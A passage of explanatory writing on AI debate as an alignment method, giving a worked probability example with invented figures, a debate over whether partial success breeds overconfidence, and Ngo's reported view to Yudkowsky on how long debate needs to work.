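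An example with invented figures shows how people can accept the same facts and disagree about progress. Suppose the five conditions are independent. Judges have a 50 per cent chance of being good enough, honest play has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the conditions on computation, training and deployment each have a 20 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is about 0.3 per cent. If theorists then raise the chance for computation to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 1.4 per cent. A proponent can say that this research made success more than four times as likely, while a critic can say that debate will still almost certainly fail and that most of the remaining difficulty lies in training and deployment.

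Some critics also worry that partial success could do harm by making careful developers overconfident. Defenders reply that the same reasoning would count against most safety work in other fields, including seat belts. The critics answer that carmakers understand cars and can learn from crashes, whereas developers can build an AI without understanding it and might not get a second chance.

Ngo thought debate had to work only long enough for people to use it to find a better method of alignment, not at every level of capability. He hoped it would, but told Yudkowsky that he had no particularly strong intuitions about whether this hope was justified.
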